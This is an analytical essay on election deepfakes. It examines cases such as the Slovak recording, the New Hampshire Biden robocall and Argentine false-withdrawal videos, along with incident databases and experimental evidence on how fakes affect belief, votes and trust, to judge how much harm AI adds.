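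Reputation seems to have mattered at least as much. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. That fear was reasonable, since 95% of likely voters in a survey Greenwood describes thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and how their supporters will react. Ridout thinks Republicans moved first because their leaders had openly supported the AI industry. The Trump administration's use of AI images may also have made the practice look normal.

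Once some campaigns had gone ahead, others followed quickly. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April. In a survey of political consultants by their professional association, 83% used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

Added harm depends on what capable actors actually do, which weakens the argument that they "already have it". A Senate campaign could always have hired a lookalike and filmed a false confession. Few did, probably because viewers would have recognised a performer and the campaign would have looked silly or dishonest. Once AI made such fakes convincing and other politicians made them respectable, some campaigns began using them. This could raise N₁ in the formula, and also h₁ if a realistic fake misleads more people than the attack ad it replaced.

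### The Talarico advertisements

These ads differed widely in the Texas Senate race. James Talarico, the Democrat, was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes in the country. In the Paxton campaign's ad with the Bible and the crayon, the fake Talarico also delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded that the campaign was "lying about a candidate in this race" and pointed to his own attempts to ban deepfakes by law.

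PolitiFact examined other ads in which Talarico seems to read out old posts from X. The posts were genuine, but he never made the recordings. A song parody about him was viewed millions of times. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female version of Talarico, made mostly or entirely with Google's AI tools.

Capable actors had an easy substitute for most of these. A traditional ad could have given voters the same facts about what Talarico had written by showing his old posts on screen while a narrator read them. The AI version adds a tone of voice and a facial expression, which may change how the words come across. A singer could have recorded the parody, and someone with Photoshop could have made Abbott's picture.

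The monologue is the hardest to replace. When a narrator claims that Talarico holds some view, viewers know the claim comes from an opponent, but a deepfake makes the words seem to come from Talarico himself. The case for added harm is therefore strongest for this ad, at least among viewers who didn't realise it was fake. Ridout thinks such ads may influence even people who recognise them as AI, and that candidates may spend their time on corrections instead of their own policies.

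Talarico won even though only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race in the two weeks up to 11 October supported the Democratic side. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. This makes it hard to tell whether the ads had no effect, backfired or won too few votes to change the result. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

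The final total was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), so advertisers added about $50 million in the last three weeks or so. Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. That is difficult to reconcile with the 81% in the October count, because raising the share that far would take about 200 more Republican ads and none from anyone else. The 90% may be a share of spending, since Republican groups already accounted for 88% of spending in October. At $187 million, AI ads would still make up less than 3% of spending on political advertising in the midterms.

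## Known election deepfakes and whether they needed AI

States, parties and campaigns made most of the fakes described so far. People who worry about newcomers usually point to a few famous cases in which someone seems to have disrupted an election with little more than a laptop. For each case, it helps to ask who made the fake, what it cost, how many people it reached, what a version without AI would have achieved, and what evidence there is that it had an effect.

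### The recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly said it was fake, but Slovak law prohibits the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, so their denials had less chance to spread. Šimečka's pro-European party, Progressive Slovakia, lost to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) presented the fake as having swung the result.

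Nobody has established who made the recording. It first spread on the messaging app Telegram, and the press freedom group IPI considers it almost impossible to identify the original source with certainty. Much of its audience came through established politicians, including Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president, who shared a link with his more than 10,000 Telegram followers.

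Tens of thousands of people heard the fake Slovak election recording, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). The true number may be higher because the recording also spread by chain email, which outsiders can't count. There is no figure for what it cost to make. Without AI, the maker would have needed an impersonator for each of the two voices, at perhaps a few hundred dollars each by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. Both impersonators would also have been potential witnesses.

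The claim that the fake decided the election rests mainly on polls, because Šimečka had been ahead before the vote and seemed to be ahead in the exit polls too. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. The exit polls can't support the claim, because pollsters conduct them after people have voted. Voters the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have reported voting for somebody else, so the gap between the exit polls and the count was a polling error.

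The size of Fico's lead also weakens the claim. His party finished about five percentage points ahead, or roughly 150,000 votes. For the recording alone to create that gap, it would have had to move 75,000 voters from Šimečka's party to Fico's, or keep 150,000 of Šimečka's voters at home. If tens of thousands of people heard it, nearly all of them would have had to change their vote. But the recording seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels, so many of them were never going to vote for Šimečka.

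De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to older causes. Pro-Russian websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, many Slovaks felt a historical attachment to Russia, and only 18% trusted their government. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. These causes can account for Fico's strong result without the recording, but they don't rule out that it had an effect, because none of them changed in the last two days before the vote. The commentary is consistent with the recording causing a loss of several thousand votes. De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that it had no effect, and they are also sceptical of researchers who play down deepfakes, because encrypted apps hide how far a fake has spread.

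The same conditions make AI look less necessary, because a public that already expected a rigged vote might have accepted a forged transcript or a rumour. Unlike a transcript, the recording offered apparent proof in Šimečka's own voice, but nobody compared the two.

### The New Hampshire call

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is far better documented, because investigators obtained emails, payment records and call logs. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which sets out the American telecoms regulator's case against Steven Kramer, corrects several popular misconceptions about the call.

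Paul Carpenter, a street magician, spent $1 generating the voice for the fake Biden robocall, but this was only a small part of the cost. Kramer paid Carpenter $150. In a statement reported in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024), Kramer said that anyone could repeat the whole operation for $500. If an impersonator had charged $300 instead of Carpenter's $150, the total would have been $650, so AI would have saved Kramer less than a quarter of the cost.

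Kramer was also experienced. He claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states and for 59 members of Congress, and he owned a firm that specialised in getting people to vote. He already had a list of likely Democratic primary voters and knew a company that would call them. Carpenter was closer to a newcomer. He could produce a president's voice in minutes, but he had no means of reaching voters and said he didn't know what Kramer would do with the recording.

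Kramer first asked the company for about 25,000 calls. It started 9,581 calls before stopping at 7:12 on the Sunday evening, but some people presumably never picked up or listened to the message. Kramer spoke of 5,000 recipients. His figure and the call count could both be right if the company tried many numbers more than once.

Whether the call needed AI depends partly on Kramer's motive. He testified at his trial that he wanted to warn people about AI in politics, according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. If that is true, a human impersonator would not have served his purpose, and he would not have made the call without voice cloning, so all of its harm counts as added harm. If he wanted to keep Democrats at home, an impersonator would have done about as well, and the added harm was close to zero.

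The FCC concluded that Kramer intended to deprive people of their vote. He also stayed silent for weeks after the news broke, and Carpenter said Kramer had asked for their emails to be deleted. This is odd behaviour for someone who wanted to raise an alarm, although he may have been afraid of prosecution.

There is very little evidence of how the call affected turnout. Fortune reported that Kramer pointed to Biden's wide victory as a sign that the call had not suppressed the vote. Biden won by around 55,000 votes, far more than the number of calls, so the call can't have changed the winner. But if it kept 2% of 5,000 recipients at home, 100 people didn't vote because of it, too few to notice in the result.

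American states record who voted in each election, so a researcher with the call logs could have run a better test by comparing turnout among the people the company called with turnout among similar people on Kramer's list whom it never reached. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The best-documented harm is to the former party chair whose family's number appeared on the caller ID. The first confused recipient called back at about 6:17, minutes after the calls began, and ten more had called by eight. The former chair spent that evening and all of the next day correcting the message.

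The $6 million fine was for the false caller ID. The FCC charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the case. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. A human impersonator using the same caller ID could have received the same fine. The FCC did not confirm that its robocall restrictions covered AI voices until after the calls.

Kramer faced 11 criminal charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover. They added that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. He never appeared in court for a separate civil case, so a federal judge ruled against him by default. The League of Women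 Voters, which brought that case with three voters, reports that the judgment awarded the voters damages and barred Kramer from running similar calls nationwide.

### The fake Macri in Buenos Aires

On the evening before Buenos Aires elected half of its city legislature in May 2025, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. In the video, he asked supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party.

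Again, the maker is unknown, but El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reported that accounts belonging to a pro-Milei group, including one attributed to a presidential adviser, spread the video. Daniel Parisini, a popular pro-Milei commentator, also shared it. Macri's allies complained to the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires at 10:57 that night, and the court ordered X to delete the posts they had identified (*Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales*, 2025).

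The video got more than 14 million views, according to a bill submitted to Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). The city had about 2.5 million eligible voters, so that is more than five views per eligible voter. Many of the views must have come from people elsewhere, people who watched more than once, or people who looked it up after hearing that it was fake. The number of voters who saw it before voting, and believed it, could be a small fraction of 14 million.

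The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) describes the clip as low quality, and it probably cost very little to make. The same accounts could have spread the same lie with a forged party statement. Macri's face and voice may have made the lie more believable to his own supporters, the people it had to convince. But Macri was alive and could contradict it, so this advantage could not last long.

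Adorni won with about 30% of the vote, against 27% for Leandro Santoro, the Peronist candidate, and 16% for Lospennato. To affect first place, the video would have had to move about three points from Lospennato to Adorni in a single night. That is about one in six of the 19% who would otherwise have voted for Lospennato. This seems unlikely for a poor-quality clip that newspapers were already calling fake, though a smaller effect is quite possible. Milei later said that the video was obviously a joke, the Buenos Aires Times (2025) reported.

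### False withdrawals in Argentina and Ireland

Two more fakes appeared before Argentina's national legislative elections in October 2025. In one, Jorge Taiana, the leading Peronist candidate in Buenos Aires province, seemed to withdraw and ask people to vote for a left-wing alliance. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that a commercial detector gave a 75% chance that the video was AI-made. The national electoral court confirmed that the list of candidates had not changed. In the other, Macri seemed to endorse a rival alliance, Provincias Unidas. La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* (2025) traced it to a real advertisement from Macri's presidential campaign ten years earlier that somebody had altered with AI.

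The same month, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, seemed to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it and Meta removed it from Facebook. Staging both the bulletin and the candidate with performers would have been harder than staging a phone call. But someone could easily have made the same claim by hand, with a fake RTÉ headline or a screenshot of an invented article. In Bangladesh, as described earlier, people used both deepfakes and forged graphics to claim falsely that candidates had withdrawn.

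The election results are poor evidence of how much either fake mattered. Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes, while Taiana's list lost Buenos Aires province by less than one percentage point. Because the margins were so different, the Irish fake might seem to have failed and the Argentine one to have cost Taiana the province, even if each had moved only 500 votes.

Inferring a fake's effect from the election result is the most common mistake in discussions of these cases. The Dial did this when it attributed Šimečka's defeat to the recording, and Kramer did it when he cited Biden's victory as evidence that his call was harmless. Everything that influenced voters during the campaign contributes to the result, so to isolate one fake's effect, a researcher needs to know how similar people voted without being exposed to it.

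Unlike the lies that Kapoor and Narayanan mainly had in mind, a false withdrawal has to convince the candidate's own supporters, who don't want it to be true. It is also one of the easiest lies to refute, since the candidate and the election authority can both deny it immediately. Timing therefore matters more for these fakes than for most other fakes, and AI is a real help to an actor who has to make one quickly.

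### What the incident lists count

Lists of incidents should give a broader view than a few famous cases. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which collects synthetic videos and images about politics, along with some cheap fakes. Researchers code each item by hand. By the end of 2024, most of the incidents were satire, followed by attempts to damage someone's reputation and then entertainment, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024).

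This breakdown by purpose is useful, but the line between satire and deception is not fixed. Milei called the Macri video a joke, and a researcher who accepted that would have to classify it as satire. A joke can also become deceptive when other people share it. Chequeado (2025), an Argentine fact-checking organisation, describes a video that its maker had labelled as a joke and that others later passed off as real. In such cases, the maker may well be a private person who did not want to mislead anyone, and the harm comes from whoever removed the label.

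The best available source for sorting incidents by who made the content is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific body. It analyses 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024.

| Source of the content | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
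|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 46% | 99 |
| Candidates and parties | 25% | 54 |
| Foreign actors | 20% | 43 |
| Others | 9% | 19 |

Only about 116 incidents, or 54%, had a known source. Candidates, parties and foreign actors were behind 97 of these, more than four in five. The panel's figures do not list private people separately, so any incidents they caused must be among the other 19. CIVICUS reports from the same review that paid commercial actors took part in 6% of incidents and worked alone in 69% of those, or about nine incidents. If those nine are among the 19, only about ten remain for private people, activists and everyone else.

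Newcomers were responsible for only 10 of the 116 incidents with a known source, but they could also have been responsible for many of the 99 without one. Their share of the total is therefore between 5%, if they made none of those 99 deepfakes, and 51%, if they made them all. CIVICUS adds that 79% of the untraceable incidents involved suspected political manipulation, but this hardly narrows the range, because the description fits both an angry supporter and a party that wants to hide its involvement. Foreign states also have good reason to stay anonymous, so it would be rash to attribute most of the 99 to newcomers.

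The 215 incidents were not all deceptive. CIVICUS calls them disinformation but also reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, for example because they made campaign material more accessible. The panel found that observers had described 69% of all the incidents, or about 148, as harmful. That figure reflects judgements about the content's role, not a measurement of its effect on voters.

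Some databases have even looser standards for recording harm. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, classifies the harm from Republican attack ads as having already occurred and states that the ads are eroding trust. The entry cites no survey or other measurement to support either claim, and software wrote the classification. Even a large number of such entries would show only how often people used deepfakes, not how many voters the deepfakes misled.

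### Cases that nobody found

Like the 78-case audit, these lists cover only what somebody noticed. India and the United States had 30 incidents each in the panel's review, together 28% of the total. Eleven countries, including Mozambique and Madagascar, were among those with the fewest, some with only one. Another ten, most with small populations, had none. CIVICUS suggests that journalists covered these elections less and that fewer people there were online. Fewer people online would mean fewer fakes, while less coverage would mean only that fewer were found, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

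Treating the discovered fakes as all the fakes can badly distort the share made by newcomers. Suppose capable actors release 100 fakes in national races, where reporters find 60% of them, and newcomers release 100 in local races, where reporters find 5%. Reporters would find 60 fakes from capable actors and five from newcomers, so newcomers would appear to have made about 8% of the fakes when they made half.

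The distortion can also change over time. CIVICUS notes that there is no comprehensive data on deepfakes in the 2025 elections because news coverage of them had declined. Fewer reports in 2025 than in 2024 would therefore not mean that people had made fewer fakes. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two trackers of AI use in the 2024 elections and describes the result only as the uses that had come to public attention.

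A researcher can avoid part of the problem by checking every post in a large sample. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* did this with 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Software flagged 5.86% of the election-related images as synthetic, including 8.66% of those from right-leaning accounts and 4.42% of those from left-leaning ones. Most of the flagged images were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones received only 0.12% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but attracted more engagement.

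This is better evidence of low reach than any list of incidents, because nobody had to notice or report an image first. But if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine images, about a third of the 5.86% would be mistakes. The sample also covered only images on public platforms in one national election, so it would have missed a cloned voice on the phone or a video in a private group, which are the most likely routes for a newcomer who wants to deceive a small town.

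### Newcomers, local races and lone operators

The international panel counted incidents only in countries with national elections, and the Canadian study covered a national election. Brazil's municipal elections of October 2024 are one of the few local contests with a count. IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites research by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that local politicians or their supporters had used AI at least 75 times in the six months before the vote. The international panel found only 30 incidents in India, which has far more voters.

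The 75 cases show that AI had reached local politics in Brazil by 2024. Some of the users must have been newcomers, since a candidate for a small-town council may have no media budget at all. But Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, so there was at most one known use for about every 74 of them. Either local fakes were rare or most of them escaped notice. The count also covers AI use of any kind, so it could include uses that deceive nobody, such as a candidate generating a flattering poster.

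Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add considerably to the risk from sexual images, and candidates are among the victims. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found that women and LGBTQIA+ candidates were disproportionately targeted with such abuse. The images may affect an election even if nobody believes them, in a way that a count of misled voters would not include, because a candidate who withdraws from public life to escape them leaves voters with less choice.

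The evidence from the 2024 American election is mostly reassuring about false voting information. Tuquero quotes the political scientist Daniel Schiff, who saw no "massive eleventh hour campaign" that misled voters about polling places. Tuquero adds that the New Hampshire call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Reporters and officials across the country were watching for another after that call, so a second one before a presidential primary or the general election would almost certainly have made the news.

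That is much less certain for a county. The New Hampshire call came to light within minutes because its false caller ID led recipients to a prominent party figure, who alerted the state's attorney general the next morning. The national press was already in the state for the primary. If someone imitates a county clerk and calls 300 homes in a place with no local newspaper, the few people who call back may find the office closed for the weekend. The Atlantic Council (2024) warned before the 2024 election that less visible races might prove less resilient. This argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that such calls took place.

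The famous cases also include few confirmed lone operators. Kramer was an experienced consultant. The unknown makers of the fakes in Slovakia and Buenos Aires may have been private individuals, but politicians and accounts with large followings spread the fakes to voters. A study by Lupa Media in Ecuador, cited by Chequeado, found coordinated, large-scale campaigns spreading AI content about the country's election, including statements falsely attributed to the presidential candidate Luisa González. Coordination on that scale suggests organised groups more than isolated individuals.

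A newcomer and a capable actor can together cause harm that neither would have caused alone. Suppose a supporter makes a fake for fun and a politician with a million followers shares it, claiming to believe it. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that politicians can use deepfakes this way to spread lies they didn't commission. The politician could always have paid for a fake but might have considered it too risky. If hundreds of supporters make fakes for free, the politician only has to choose one, and can say afterwards that it looked genuine. The formula for added harm would count such a fake as entry because a newcomer made it, though most of the harm would depend on the politician's audience.

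Newcomers acting alone probably add little harm in national elections, because the fakes that reached large audiences did so with help from established actors. Whether they add much harm in local elections is an open question. Researchers could investigate by contacting a random sample of election offices instead of waiting for reports. If they asked 1,000 offices about the last election and none had encountered a cloned voice or a false withdrawal announcement, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 of all offices had encountered one. Officials can't report a fake they never heard about, so the researchers would also have to question a sample of voters in the same places.

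## What fakes do to belief, votes and trust

Researchers can isolate a fake's effect on voters through an experiment, but not from an election result. They show the fake to people chosen at random, show the others something else, and compare the two groups.

The size of a fake's effect depends heavily on whether a study measures belief, opinion of the candidate or votes. If 1,000 people watch the fake video about closing rural hospitals, perhaps 400 will believe it, 100 will think worse of the candidate and five will change their vote. The first number is 80 times the last. The formula for added harm can therefore overstate the effect on votes when it counts misled voters, since most of them may vote as they would have anyway. Fakes may also reduce trust in genuine footage, even among people who never saw the video.

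### Belief

To measure what AI adds, researchers have to compare a deepfake with the same lie told another way. Barari, Lucas and Munger did this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with a professional actor and industry partners. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes the experiment. In autumn 2020, 5,724 American adults looked at an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an attack ad or nothing extra.

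The video fooled 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. If the six groups were about the same size, each had roughly 950 people, so the experiment could have missed an advantage for video of up to about four percentage points. The results still make a large advantage unlikely, at least for the deepfakes of 2020.

Better tools may have changed this, especially for sound. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants had to tell real political speeches from invented ones. Deepfakes with a synthetic voice were harder to spot than the same deepfakes with a voice actor. This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, which treats a hired voice as an adequate substitute for a clone. But participants also judged speeches more accurately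 with sound and pictures than from a transcript alone, so adding video to a lie can give viewers more chances to notice that something is wrong.

An Irish experiment is more relevant to newcomers because its deepfakes were homemade. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes how the researchers invented damaging stories about two well-known politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and presented the stories as audio, video or text. Some participants later "remembered" the events, but the deepfakes were not clearly more effective than text.

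A fake's content also affects whether people believe it. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% recognised a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised a fake Donald Trump resigning before the election. People looking for fakes are presumably more suspicious than people scrolling through their phones. Still, the results suggest that anyone inventing a scandal faces a trade-off, because fewer people believe more damaging stories. A false message that a polling station has moved avoids this trade-off, because it sounds dull but can still stop people from voting.

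### Influence after a warning

Even viewers who know that a video is fake may be influenced by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to a bribe. They then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

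The second experiment used both a genuine recording of an actor and a version with a different face. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video was one. These were the average guilt ratings:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

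A control group, which watched a version with noise over the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised the average by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, which is still over a third of the original effect. Disbelief in the warning may explain some of the remaining effect but not all of it, because in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

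The third experiment used a video from a newer AI generator, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Without a warning, 87.5% of people who watched the fake video believed the confession, compared with 83.3% of those who watched the real one. With a specific warning, 56% still believed the fake. Current tools can evidently be as convincing as real footage in such a test, although each group had only 50 to 60 people.

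This may be partly because Carter doesn't exist. Participants may have answered as they would about a film character, whom they can call guilty without thinking the film is real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A warning might work better if the governor were real, because viewers would be judging an actual person.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with larger samples. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver, much like the staged accusation against Kamala Harris. A warning reduced the video's effect but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness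 sought publicity and had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the effect. People may keep using the accusation to fill the gap in the story because the warning removes the only suspect without offering another.

### Attitudes towards politicians

Most evidence suggests that fakes damage a politician's reputation somewhat, but it is less clear that AI makes the damage worse. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake lowered her score on a "feeling thermometer" (usually 0 for very cold to 100 for very warm) by 4.53 points compared with no fake, according to Nieman Lab's report on an early version of the study. The fake audio and text lowered it nearly as much, and the differences were not statistically significant.

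The deepfake also didn't do significantly more damage than the attack ad. If that result holds for the AI ads of 2026, a campaign that replaces an ordinary attack ad with a deepfake gains little among viewers, and h₁ stays close to h₀. It may not hold, because participants in the experiment saw one clip in a feed, whereas a television campaign can show an ad like the fake Talarico monologue for weeks.

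Genuine political videos have a similarly small persuasive advantage over text. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 political clips, either as video or as a detailed transcript. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video. Video had a much smaller effect on their attitudes and intentions.

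But in an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos about sex, corruption and prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while text-only versions did not (Dan 2025, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*). Because Dan used several scandals, the result depends less on the details of one invented story than the Warren result does. The results may also differ because most Americans had firm opinions of Warren by late 2020. If fakes do more harm to candidates voters know less well, the experiments on famous politicians understate the danger in local races, but showing this would take a direct comparison.

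A deepfake can do damage even when viewers don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. It hurt her reputation even among viewers who realised it was fake, though most of the effect had faded when the study ended about a week later.

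In *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025), the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor argues that a fake can link a politician with a disgusting act in viewers' minds without convincing anyone that it happened. Cavedon-Taylor adds that a crude edited photo or a meme can do this just as well and is easier to make. If so, AI adds little to this harm.

### Votes

Surveys can make propaganda look extremely powerful. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 about claims from real Russian or Iranian propaganda, such as that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Among people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read articles by GPT-3.

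An article that changes the answers of 20% of survey participants is unlikely to change the votes of 20% of the electorate. Participants read what researchers give them and answer straight away, usually about a subject they have hardly considered. Voters can ignore an article, forget it or hear the opposite the next day, and they usually know which party they prefer.

Field experiments, which test real campaign activity on real voters, find much smaller effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews several. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Their own nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect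 on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

The study by Aggarwal and colleagues was large enough to detect a very small effect. For eight months in 2020, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 online ads against Trump. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. These effects are tiny for so many ads, but they could decide a very close state.

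None of these campaigns used deepfakes, and a shocking lie may affect voters differently from an honest ad. The best evidence on a covert operation comes from Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading. Posts from news organisations and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

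The study was observational, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. It also covered only Twitter, while much of the agency's audience was on Facebook and Instagram. But its result is consistent with the field experiments, and it shows that a large total can mislead, because millions of views may come mostly from a small group who have already made up their minds.

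### Repetition

The formula for added harm multiplies the number of fakes by the average harm per fake. If people become more likely to believe a claim each time they encounter it, the average harm rises with the number of fakes, and cheap production could matter even though no single fake does much harm.

Repeating a statement can make people more likely to believe it. A familiar statement takes less effort to understand, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widespread than it is. But readers who see the same words again and again may recognise a campaign and resist it. Its organisers can avoid this by using AI to reword the message each time.

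Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested the persuasive effect of AI-paraphrased posts on 1,200 people. They used posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Some participants saw identical posts ("CopyPasta"), others saw versions reworded by ChatGPT ("AIPasta"), and a control group saw different posts.

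Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief overall. AIPasta raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, which could easily be chance. It also raised people's estimates of how many others agreed with the broader story by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical posts raised those estimates by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two kinds was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording works better than copying.

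Identical posts made people less willing to share the message, but AIPasta's reworded posts did not, which seems to be its clearer advantage. Software for detecting AI text also failed to recognise the reworded posts. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Dash and colleagues found that AIPasta increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. That could matter for fabricated evidence of a rigged count, which can do harm even if only one side's supporters believe it.

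Simon and Altay doubt that months of repetition would have a larger effect than one session, noting that voters who saw 754 ads hardly changed. They also cite research in which repeating Trump's false statements increased belief among Republicans but reduced it among Democrats, and in which the illusory truth effect disappeared when people did not trust the source. So an anonymous network can't count on repetition to win over its opponents.

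### Trust in real footage

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises experiments on the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. More than 15,000 American adults took part in five of the experiments. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim increased support for the politician across the political spectrum.

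The excuse worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. People evidently still regarded video as strong evidence during the experiments, between 2020 and 2022. This suggests the dividend from deepfakes was small at the time, because politicians could already deny a written report without mentioning AI. The dividend could grow if convincing fake videos become common, because people may then come to doubt video as readily as they doubt text.

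Suppose 100 damaging videos of politicians appear in a year, of which 95 are genuine and five are fake. All five politicians in the fakes say the videos are fake, and half of those in genuine videos falsely say the same. The video is then genuine in 47.5 of the 52.5 cases where a politician calls it fake, or 90%, so voters should mostly ignore the excuse. If 30 of the 100 videos are fake, the figure falls to 35 out of 65, or 54%, and the excuse is nearly as likely to be true as false. Newcomers who post many fakes can therefore help powerful politicians dismiss genuine videos, even politicians they oppose.

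There is some evidence that awareness of deepfakes already weakens belief in real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning lowered the guilt rating for the genuine recording from 2.18 to 1.49. The warning did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, so they seem to have become vaguely more doubtful. A false label on the genuine recording lowered the rating to 1.29, but in the third experiment the fall after a false label was smaller and not statistically significant.

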